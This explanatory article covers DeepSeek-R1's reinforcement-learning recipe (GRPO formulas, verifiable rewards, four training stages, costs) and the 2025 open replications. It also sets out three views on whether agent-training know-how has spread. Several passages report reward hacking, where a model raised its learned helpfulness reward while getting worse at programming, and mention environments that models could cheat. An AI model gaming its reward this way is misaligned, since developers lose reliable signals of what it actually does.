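# Open replication of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement-learning recipe, and whether the know-how for training AI agents has spread

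## What DeepSeek-R1 showed and what DeepSeek published

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out long working before it answers and can check that working or start again. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, in September 2024 but had explained little about its training. R1 scored about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and described the training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It did not release the training data or code.

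Anyone with a model's weights can run it or train it further, but making a comparable model from another starting point takes know-how: the algorithm, its settings, the tasks and data, the software, and experience of what goes wrong. A recipe is a written training procedure complete enough for others to attempt. During 2025 and 2026, academics, small companies and open-source groups rebuilt DeepSeek's recipe, repaired parts of it, and extended it to agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and responding to the results. Whether the know-how for training agents has now spread beyond the leading developers, the few companies with the most capable models, depends first on how much DeepSeek disclosed.

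### Imitation and reward

R1's training started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which is a model that has learned only to predict text. It has 671 billion parameters (individual weights) and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but answers questions badly. Given a question, it may continue with more questions or ramble without stopping.

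The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers token by token. The result depends heavily on the examples. SFT on answers written by a stronger model is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no example answers are needed. For chatbots, the scorer had usually been a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences between answers. Training can exploit flaws in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek documented a case in the supplement to the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The score from its reward model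 for helpfulness kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming-contest problems.

Verifiable rewards replace the learned judge with a program. The program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and the result is the reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues. They used a checking function instead of a reward model for mathematics and for instructions that a program can verify, in a small final stage of training on about 10,000 prompts. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert writes that the field now sees this work as a precursor of R1.

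The idea was in print before R1, and DeepSeek mostly added scale. Lambert compared his team's training with DeepSeek's the day after the release, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. His team had normally trained for hundreds of RL steps, and for only about 50 on its largest models, while DeepSeek had trained for thousands.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

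Before R1, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running RL directly on the base model, with no SFT first. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own pair of tags. It deliberately left out any advice on how to reason, to see what RL would produce by itself.

At each step, DeepSeek drew 32 questions and had the model answer each one 16 times, which gave 512 rollouts, or complete attempts. A program called a verifier then checked each rollout and gave it a reward. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the verifier ran the code against test cases. Rollouts that put the reasoning between the right tags earned a separate format reward. DeepSeek used no neural reward model at this point because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in long runs, and retraining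 them takes extra computing.

The questions needed answers that a program could check. The Nature supplement lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

To turn scores into adjustments of the model's weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each attempt's score with a forecast from a second network, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. The second network takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to train because it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer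 that the model may still revise. GRPO doesn't need this network because it has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the average.

The main benefits of GRPO over PPO seem to be lower cost and convenience. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the default setting in most open-source versions, but came close once DeepSeek tuned that setting.

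GRPO first computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers to one question (16 for R1-Zero) and $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. The mean and standard deviation (std) are over all $G$ rewards. The advantage $A_i$ is how many standard deviations an answer's reward is above or below the group's mean.

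Suppose the model answers a question 8 times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. With 16 answers, its advantage is about +3.87 if it is the only correct one and about +0.26 if 15 are correct.

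The update then changes the weights so as to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over questions $q$ and the model's answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$ to each. The term $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model with its current weights gives answer $o_i$ to question $q$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)$ is that probability under the weights that produced the answer. Their ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and changes with the weights. Raising $\rho_i$ raises $J$ when $A_i$ is positive and lowers it when $A_i$ is negative, so training makes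 an answer more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum takes the smaller of the two products. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good answer's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and decreases in a bad answer's probability once it falls to 0.8 times its old value. This keeps one batch of answers from moving the model too far. For the first RL stage of the full R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon=10$, a much looser limit. The upper bound is then 11 and the lower bound is −9. Because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, bad answers were not clipped at all.

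The last term is a penalty for drift. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek estimated the divergence from each sampled answer as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1,$$

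which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. A fixed reference would tie thousands of steps of training to the starting point, so DeepSeek regularly replaced it with the latest version of the model. In a smaller run on a model with 32 billion parameters it did so every 400 steps and set $\beta$ to 0.001.

These formulas treat an answer as one unit, whereas *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio to each token separately and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, concluded from this in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that dead ends and detours in a correct answer earn as much credit as the useful steps. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

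### When a group of answers gives no signal

If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the advantage formula is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes every advantage exactly zero. The question then uses computing time without changing the model, apart from any effect of the drift penalty. Some later variants of GRPO discard such groups. The training objective in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, admits only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

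RL of this kind therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. Kambhampati said of a group of 15 wrong guesses, "There is no learning signal whatsoever." If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer.

DeepSeek's first attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on DeepSeek's main test. Both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek saw gains with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it advised other researchers to use large ones. But size can't be the only factor. In the same supplement, DeepSeek reports a run on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own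 instruction-following version.

R1-Zero's best-known result was also on AIME 2024. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students, and its answers are all whole numbers, which makes them easy to check. During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The final score is from the revised version of the paper; the January version reported 71.0%.) Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question brought the score to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

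The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not trained for this directly, and in its January paper it described an "aha moment" in which the model reconsidered its approach. The reviewers wanted less of that language, and DeepSeek toned it down. The higher scores are easier to interpret than the word counts, though researchers still dispute whether RL gave the model a new ability or made it succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally.

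The base model's training data may have included web pages with the 2024 contest problems. DeepSeek also tested the finished R1 on the 2025 contest, whose problems came out after its training. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems, so memorized answers can explain little of the 2025 result.

### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero solved hard problems, but it mixed Chinese and English in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

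The first stage, which DeepSeek calls the cold start, dealt with readability and the instability of early RL on a raw base model. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a legible format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 (the chat model built on the same base) rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then used thousands of these examples for SFT. The motive was largely commercial, as DeepSeek found that users like reasoning written in the first person. It warned that the vivid style comes from its own engineering and may make users too trusting.

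DeepSeek then applied reasoning RL, much as it had for R1-Zero, to improve the model's problem-solving. It added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the intended language, because the model had started mixing languages again during training. In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency declined steadily without this reward and remained stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores, a drop that DeepSeek accepted.

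By then the model was good at questions with checkable answers but had practiced little else. For the third stage, DeepSeek used it to generate many solutions and kept only the correct ones, a technique known as rejection sampling. A simple rule couldn't check the answers to some of these questions, so DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge them against a reference. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and similar work, partly from the data behind DeepSeek-V3. It then ran SFT again, starting from the base model, on all of the roughly 800,000 examples.

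The fourth stage was a second round of RL on all kinds of requests, to make the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful content. DeepSeek still used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. For everything else it used learned reward models, which introduced the risk of reward hacking that it had avoided in R1-Zero.

The Nature supplement lists scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate versions of R1 and the final model on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The scores give an idea of what each stage contributed.

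| Model | Latest training stage | Medium problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1 | RL on all kinds of request | 83.5% | 34.4% |

The large gains from R1-Zero to R1 were in general usefulness. The score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 46.6% to 83.3%, and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges open-ended answers, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Programming also improved a good deal, mostly in the first two stages of the pipeline. Contest mathematics hardly improved. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, and did worse on a Chinese olympiad test (78.8% against 88.1%). A group that only wanted a strong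 mathematics solver could therefore skip most of the pipeline.

DeepSeek also found a cheaper way to make a small reasoning model. It used the 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with SFT alone. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same Qwen base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL instead. For anyone with a modest budget, training on R1's outputs gave better results for the money and required much less know-how.

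### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, each on 512 of Nvidia's H800 graphics processors (GPUs), which the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. Making the data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The cost table in the supplement lists a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

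That figure leaves out the base model from which R1 was trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same rental rate, nearly all of it for the base model. R1's own training added about 5% to that. An independent calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes the V3 figure plausible. It uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours from the size of the model and its training data. The calculation does not test the R1 figure, for which DeepSeek is the only source.

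Both sums also cover only successful runs. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 table omits the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters. It also leaves out DeepSeek's failed attempts to score each step of the reasoning with a separate model and to use a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo.

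DeepSeek had released the weights of V3-Base, so anyone repeating the work can start from them and avoid the larger of the two costs. A start-up or a well-funded university group could afford the smaller one, provided that the run works the first time.

### What DeepSeek released, and when

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models under the MIT licence, which lets other developers train on R1's outputs. The accompanying paper gave the GRPO formulas, the template, the kinds of reward, the order of the four stages and an account of what had failed. Lambert, writing at Interconnects, thought this enough to set the direction of the field, and observed that new technical recipes rarely protect a company for long. But he noted that DeepSeek had not described the scale of the rewards, the software that ran the RL, or the training questions, which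 he called "absolutely crucial". He considered many details of the algorithm interchangeable, but not the data or the reward setup.

The version in *Nature*, dated 17 September 2025, supplied some of the missing details. Its supplement gives the number and type of RL questions, the rule for scoring them, many of the settings, several of the prompts DeepSeek used to make data, and the costs. It also describes the four parts of the RL software: one generates rollouts, one runs the reward and reference models, one applies the rule-based checks, and one updates the weights. The first part uses vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

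Peer review also addressed an accusation that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January had suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed this. If they were right, the published recipe would have left out its most important part and would not have worked for anyone else. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers those models had written. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he could not be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested the recipe was good enough without such examples. The run on Qwen2-Math-7B also supports this. Alibaba released that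 model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it cannot have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. However, its score was modest, and the run shows only that RL can get started without such material.

DeepSeek has never released the training code, and it has released only a small sample of the training data, which includes the 800,000 examples, the cold-start set and the RL questions. The code it did publish runs the finished model but cannot train one. The descriptions in *Nature* are detailed enough for an engineer to know what to build, but they came eight months after the weights. By then, outside groups had already had to collect their own questions, write their own verifiers and assemble their own training software.

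## Three views of what has spread

Training a model takes several kinds of know-how, and one kind can spread while another stays with the company that developed it. People who disagree about whether the know-how has spread are often thinking of different kinds.

### Five layers of know-how

| Layer | What it includes | What an outside group can do once it has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The rule that turns scores into changes to the weights, such as GRPO | Program the rule from public documents and explain why it works |
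| Settings | Group size, clipping limits, maximum answer length, speed of learning | Choose good values for a new model instead of copying those for an old one |
| Tasks and data | Questions, verifiers and examples for SFT | Make tasks in a new field that teach the model something and are hard to cheat |
| Software | Programs that generate rollouts, check them and update the weights across many GPUs | Run training reliably at the size it needs, with programs that anyone can get |
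| Practical experience | Judgment about whether a run is healthy and what to try if it isn't | Rescue a failing run, and succeed at something nobody has published |

Meeting the standard in the last column takes more than repeating a published result. A group can download DeepSeek's formulas, someone else's questions and a ready-made program, and reproduce a mathematics score without knowing how to train a model for any other job.

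The algorithm, GRPO, spread most easily because DeepSeek had published it a year before R1. The training settings took longer to spread. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and two universities, reports that many groups had struggled to match DeepSeek's results and suggests that the R1 paper left out critical details. The researchers published their own settings, code and training questions eight weeks after R1 came out.

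Tasks become much more demanding when the model is an agent. A mathematics task is just a question and its answer, but an agent needs an environment, which combines a task with tools, files and a verifier. To practice fixing a software bug, for example, the model needs a copy of the project, a computer to run it on, and tests that a fake repair won't pass. The software has to manage thousands of these computers and isolate them so that the model can't do damage. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Johannes Hagemann of the start-up Prime Intellect described such infrastructure as "locked behind the walls of the big labs". His company supplies an alternative, so he has a reason to stress the shortage.

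Practical experience is the hardest layer to write down. To catch reward hacking, for example, someone has to know to check other scores while the reward is still rising. People gain this judgment by running experiments and take it with them when they change jobs. Hagemann's colleague Will Brown sees the small number of people with this experience as a bottleneck, according to the developer conference organizer AI Engineer. Brown hopes shared tools will let more people learn the work.

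Computing power affects who can acquire know-how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes most of AI companies' spending on computing to experiments. A group with few GPUs may get little practice even if it reads every paper.

### The fast-spread view

On the fast-spread view, the method is so simple that others can rebuild it within months of a published account, and sometimes after learning only that it works. A week after R1's release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 397* (2025) that "none of this is that complicated." He summed up the work as taking a very good model, building sensible RL software and running it. Because DeepSeek had released both the model and the method, he thought the spread of reasoning models could not be reversed.

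Miles Brundage, in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, drew a similar lesson from several years at OpenAI. Other companies had matched each of OpenAI's advances using a broadly similar and fairly simple recipe, typically within months and at most a few years. They usually paid less, because by then researchers had published many useful tricks. Brundage concluded that the United States had no secret ingredient to protect.

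A method can spread in several ways. Lambert, writing at Interconnects, pointed to leaks and to the motivation rivals get from proof that something can be done. Epoch AI adds gossip and job changes, and gives an example from outside language models. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with limited public information.

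By September 2025, replications of R1 had helped persuade Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face that the recipe probably didn't need OpenAI's outputs. He told Scientific American it was now "fairly clear" that pure RL could produce very high performance. In the same article, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's RL work on language models. Sun's remark is about R1's influence, and a method can be hard to use well even if it is widely copied.

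The debate has since shifted to agents. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. "Nothing stays secret forever," they write, especially with the help of distillation. They find that models with downloadable weights have caught up faster in each cycle.

This is good evidence that know-how passes between well-funded companies, but weaker evidence that it reaches universities and small firms. Brundage's own list of what a developer needs includes millions to billions of dollars' worth of computing and data, and dozens to hundreds of very talented staff. The recent models that Cloutier and colleagues count as catching up come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, which have far more money and staff than a typical research group.

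### The held-back view

On the held-back view, companies publish what others could have worked out anyway and keep the parts that take the most work. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek's later model V4 as an example. DeepSeek released the weights with a paper of more than 50 pages on the model's design and training, but described the training data in only two paragraphs. Raoof and colleagues, whose OpenThoughts-Agent project publishes data for training agents, conclude that outside researchers can't easily find out how companies train broadly capable agents. DeepSeek is more open than most of its competitors, so it probably kept the description short on purpose.

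Environments are also mostly private. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at leading developers, newer AI companies and start-ups that build environments. It describes making environments and tasks as a key bottleneck, and the growing market for them as largely closed to outsiders. Without varied, high-quality tasks, a developer that spends more on RL risks wasting much of the money.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes the difficulties of training agents with reinforcement learning. The environments have to be varied, and the model must not be able to earn rewards by cheating. Verifiers make mistakes, which add noise to the rewards. Large runs also generate rollouts while they update the weights, so the training has to allow for rollouts from a slightly outdated version of the model. The essay supports only part of the held-back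 view. It presents these as serious problems that each developer has to solve for itself, but it predicts that Chinese companies will manage without American help.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, sees a general lack of first-rate recipes for post-training, all the training that follows the base model. He thinks this lack is most serious for people adapting a model to a field that academic tests don't cover. For example, a company that wants an agent to handle its insurance claims can't just download the questions that others used to train models in mathematics.

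Greater spending on computing adds to the advantage. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of a release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving.

However, others may be able to make equally good data even if a company keeps its own secret. Raoof and colleagues responded to the gap in public data by releasing their own training sets and the procedure for making them. The held-back view therefore depends on how well such substitutes work and whether outsiders can produce them as fast as the leading developers move on to new kinds of task.

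### The borrowed-model view

On the borrowed-model view, outsiders have mostly gained access to finished models and the text those models produce. They start from a base model that a large company paid to train and often train it further on answers from a stronger one, so a good result may owe little to their own skill.

Some early commentary on R1 fits this view, although the commentators did not hold it. Clark called making a powerful model "kind of easy", but only "if you have a good model to start with". Lambert advised groups repeating the work that R1 itself was probably the easiest source of cold-start examples. Three weeks after R1's release, Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 399* that Prime Intellect had published 1.4 million examples for training reasoning models, and presented this as proof that R1 made such datasets easy to produce.

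The people who do think borrowed outputs played a leading role are mainly discussing large Chinese companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of its model Claude. It writes that the three companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An unnamed US official went further in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, and said Washington believes large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

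A strong model can help with RL as well as provide answers to imitate. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that Chinese developers can use leading models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in RL, and that companies also collect outputs to create tens of thousands of RL tasks. If this works well, access to a leading model can make up for much of the missing tasks and data. Lambert replied to Thompson in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation mainly helps with the early fine-tuning, and that a great deal of work remains after it.

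Most versions of the view are more moderate than the official's. Thompson thinks distillation gives Chinese companies a big advantage but does not explain all of their success. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, say distillation makes the companies' abilities look more home-grown than they are. They also credit the companies with genuine advances and accept that the size of the effect is unclear. Anthropic has an interest because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips.

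None of these writers claims that university replications of R1 worked only because of borrowed models, but academics have also worried about depending on other developers' models. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for more advanced companies to make breakthroughs.

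If the borrowed-model view is right, outsiders would fall behind once the companies they rely on stopped releasing weights and blocked the copying of outputs. That could happen, because companies change their minds about openness. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its best models early in 2026, according to Stratechery, and by July was planning to release them again.

### Questions that divide the views

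Each view could be right about a different part of agent training. The algorithm might be common knowledge while good environments remain scarce, and borrowed models might partly make up for that scarcity. Five questions help determine how far each view is right.

If the reported gains shrink or disappear under careful testing, outsiders have learned less than their papers suggest, which favors the held-back view. The fast-spread view requires the gains to hold up, but that wouldn't be enough to establish it, because the gains could still have come from the model the group started with.

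It therefore matters whether the recipe or the borrowed model produced the gains. If the fast-spread view is right, the recipe should work on base models from different companies, without answers from a stronger model. If it works on only one family of models, or mainly after distillation, that would support the borrowed-model view.

Another question is whether the method also works for tool use. If small groups can train good agents with much the same algorithm and environments they make themselves, the fast-spread view applies to agents as well as to mathematics. If they fail for lack of good environments, that favors the held-back view. If they succeed mostly by imitating the recorded work of stronger agents, that favors the borrowed-model view.

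A lasting lead by the top developers would fit the held-back view best if it came from private environments. A lead due to computing power alone is compatible with the fast-spread view, because outsiders could know how to train a better model but be unable to afford the computing power.

Finally, AI might supply the expertise that outsiders lack. If an AI agent can write the training software, build environments and work out why a run is failing, a small team needs much less experience of its own, and the fast-spread view becomes more plausible even for groups with no specialists. If only the leading companies' own models are good enough to do this, the team depends on those companies and could lose access to that expertise. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that the leading companies could pull further ahead by running more copies of the best models on their own research, which would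 favor the held-back view.

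## How outsiders reproduced the reasoning results in 2025

Outside researchers published their first results within four days of R1's release. Elie Bakouch, an engineer at Hugging Face, complained in TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) that the lack of data, experimental details and intermediate versions of the model made replication difficult. The 2025 projects described below differ greatly in how much of R1 they reproduced, and none rebuilt the full model.

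### The first week

On 24 January, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released *TinyZero*, code that trains a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, for example, a correct answer is 25 + 6 × 4. The game suits RL well because a program can generate any number of puzzles and check the answers exactly. Even an untrained model will also sometimes hit the target by luck, which gives the training something to reinforce.

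The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, put the computing cost at under $30, and their training script uses only two GPUs. They reported that the model learned to check its attempts and look for other combinations. The project reproduced the basic mechanism of R1-Zero at a cost a student could afford. But a player can solve the number game by searching a fairly small set of combinations, so success is weak evidence that the same training would work on contest mathematics or programming.

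A day later, *7B Model and 8K Examples* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a result on real mathematics from the SimpleRL project at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The researchers applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, using 8,000 problems from MATH and a rule that checked the final answer. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, or from 5 to 10 of the 30 problems. SFT on the same 8,000 examples instead lowered the average to 26.5%.

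Alibaba's instruction-following version of the model averaged 43.8%, although Alibaba had used 2.5 million examples for SFT, 618,000 for a reward model, and 66,000 questions for RL. SimpleRL therefore gained a lot from very little data. Part of its gain may have come from tidier answers, because the base model tended to mix text with code and RL quickly reduced this.

Many of these experiments predate R1's release. Zeng and colleagues had independently arrived at nearly the same method, using PPO instead of GRPO. This is better evidence than a copy would be for the view that the know-how spread quickly. Their model still scored far below R1, which solved 79.8% of the same contest problems.

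Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, announced about a week after R1's release, was the most ambitious of the early projects. Its plan, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, was to replicate DeepSeek's small distilled models by training on R1's answers, repeat the RL behind R1-Zero, and then take a base model through all the stages of R1. The launch post was "not a claim that we've reproduced R1 yet", one of its writers told readers on Hugging Face.

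After a week, Hugging Face reported that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published scores on a set of 500 MATH problems. This confirmed how well DeepSeek's models performed but didn't test how DeepSeek had trained them. The team completed the first part of its plan on 26 May 2025, when it released 350,000 checked solutions written by R1, along with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them. The model was about as good at reasoning as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

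Open-R1 seems to have gone no further. A reader in a June 2026 Hacker News discussion, *Open Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1*, pointed out that the last update was more than a year old. The project therefore reproduced the distillation but not the RL pipeline. Its by-products were more influential, since other groups trained on its problem sets and used Math-Verify, Hugging Face's free program for checking mathematical answers.

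### Longer answers and larger models

DeepScaleR, released in February by a group called the Agentica Project, started from a model that could already reason. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the replications by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), the developers took the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on about 40,000 contest problems. They first limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and finally to 24,000.

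Early training takes less compute with a low limit, because the model spends less time generating each answer. But a limit that is too low cuts off answers that would have been right, and the verifier gives them no reward. Raising the limit in stages is a compromise. The score on AIME 2024 improved at each stage, from 28.9% at the start to 43.1%, which was better than o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1. RL could evidently improve a very small model, at least after that model had learned to reason from R1's answers.

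DeepSeek's RL run on the base model Qwen2.5-32B had reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, tried to match that run from the same model and reached 48.1%. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, released their code, settings, weights and all 129,000 training problems.

Their reward was simpler than DeepSeek's, with no bonus for format, and they left out the drift penalty. They also used PPO instead of GRPO, and found that two of its settings, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, mattered a great deal. PPO calculates the advantage of the token at position $t$ as

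$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the second network's forecast of the reward at that point in the answer, and $r_t$ is zero until the answer ends. With both settings at 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the forecast. With $\lambda=0.95$, a common default, the direct influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token between it and the token being scored. At 100 tokens, about 0.6% is left. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the early steps of an answer would get almost no direct signal about whether it was right. The result of DeepSeek's own comparison of PPO and GRPO, published later, also depended on $\lambda$.

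Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but their steps were much larger. At each step, the model generated 8,192 answers, 64 for each of 128 questions. The run had 1,100 such steps, plus 100 more on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, for a total of about 9.8 million answers. If DeepSeek used 512 answers per step, as it did for R1-Zero, 10,000 steps would have taken about 5.1 million. The replication probably matched DeepSeek's score without using less compute.

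### What DAPO repaired

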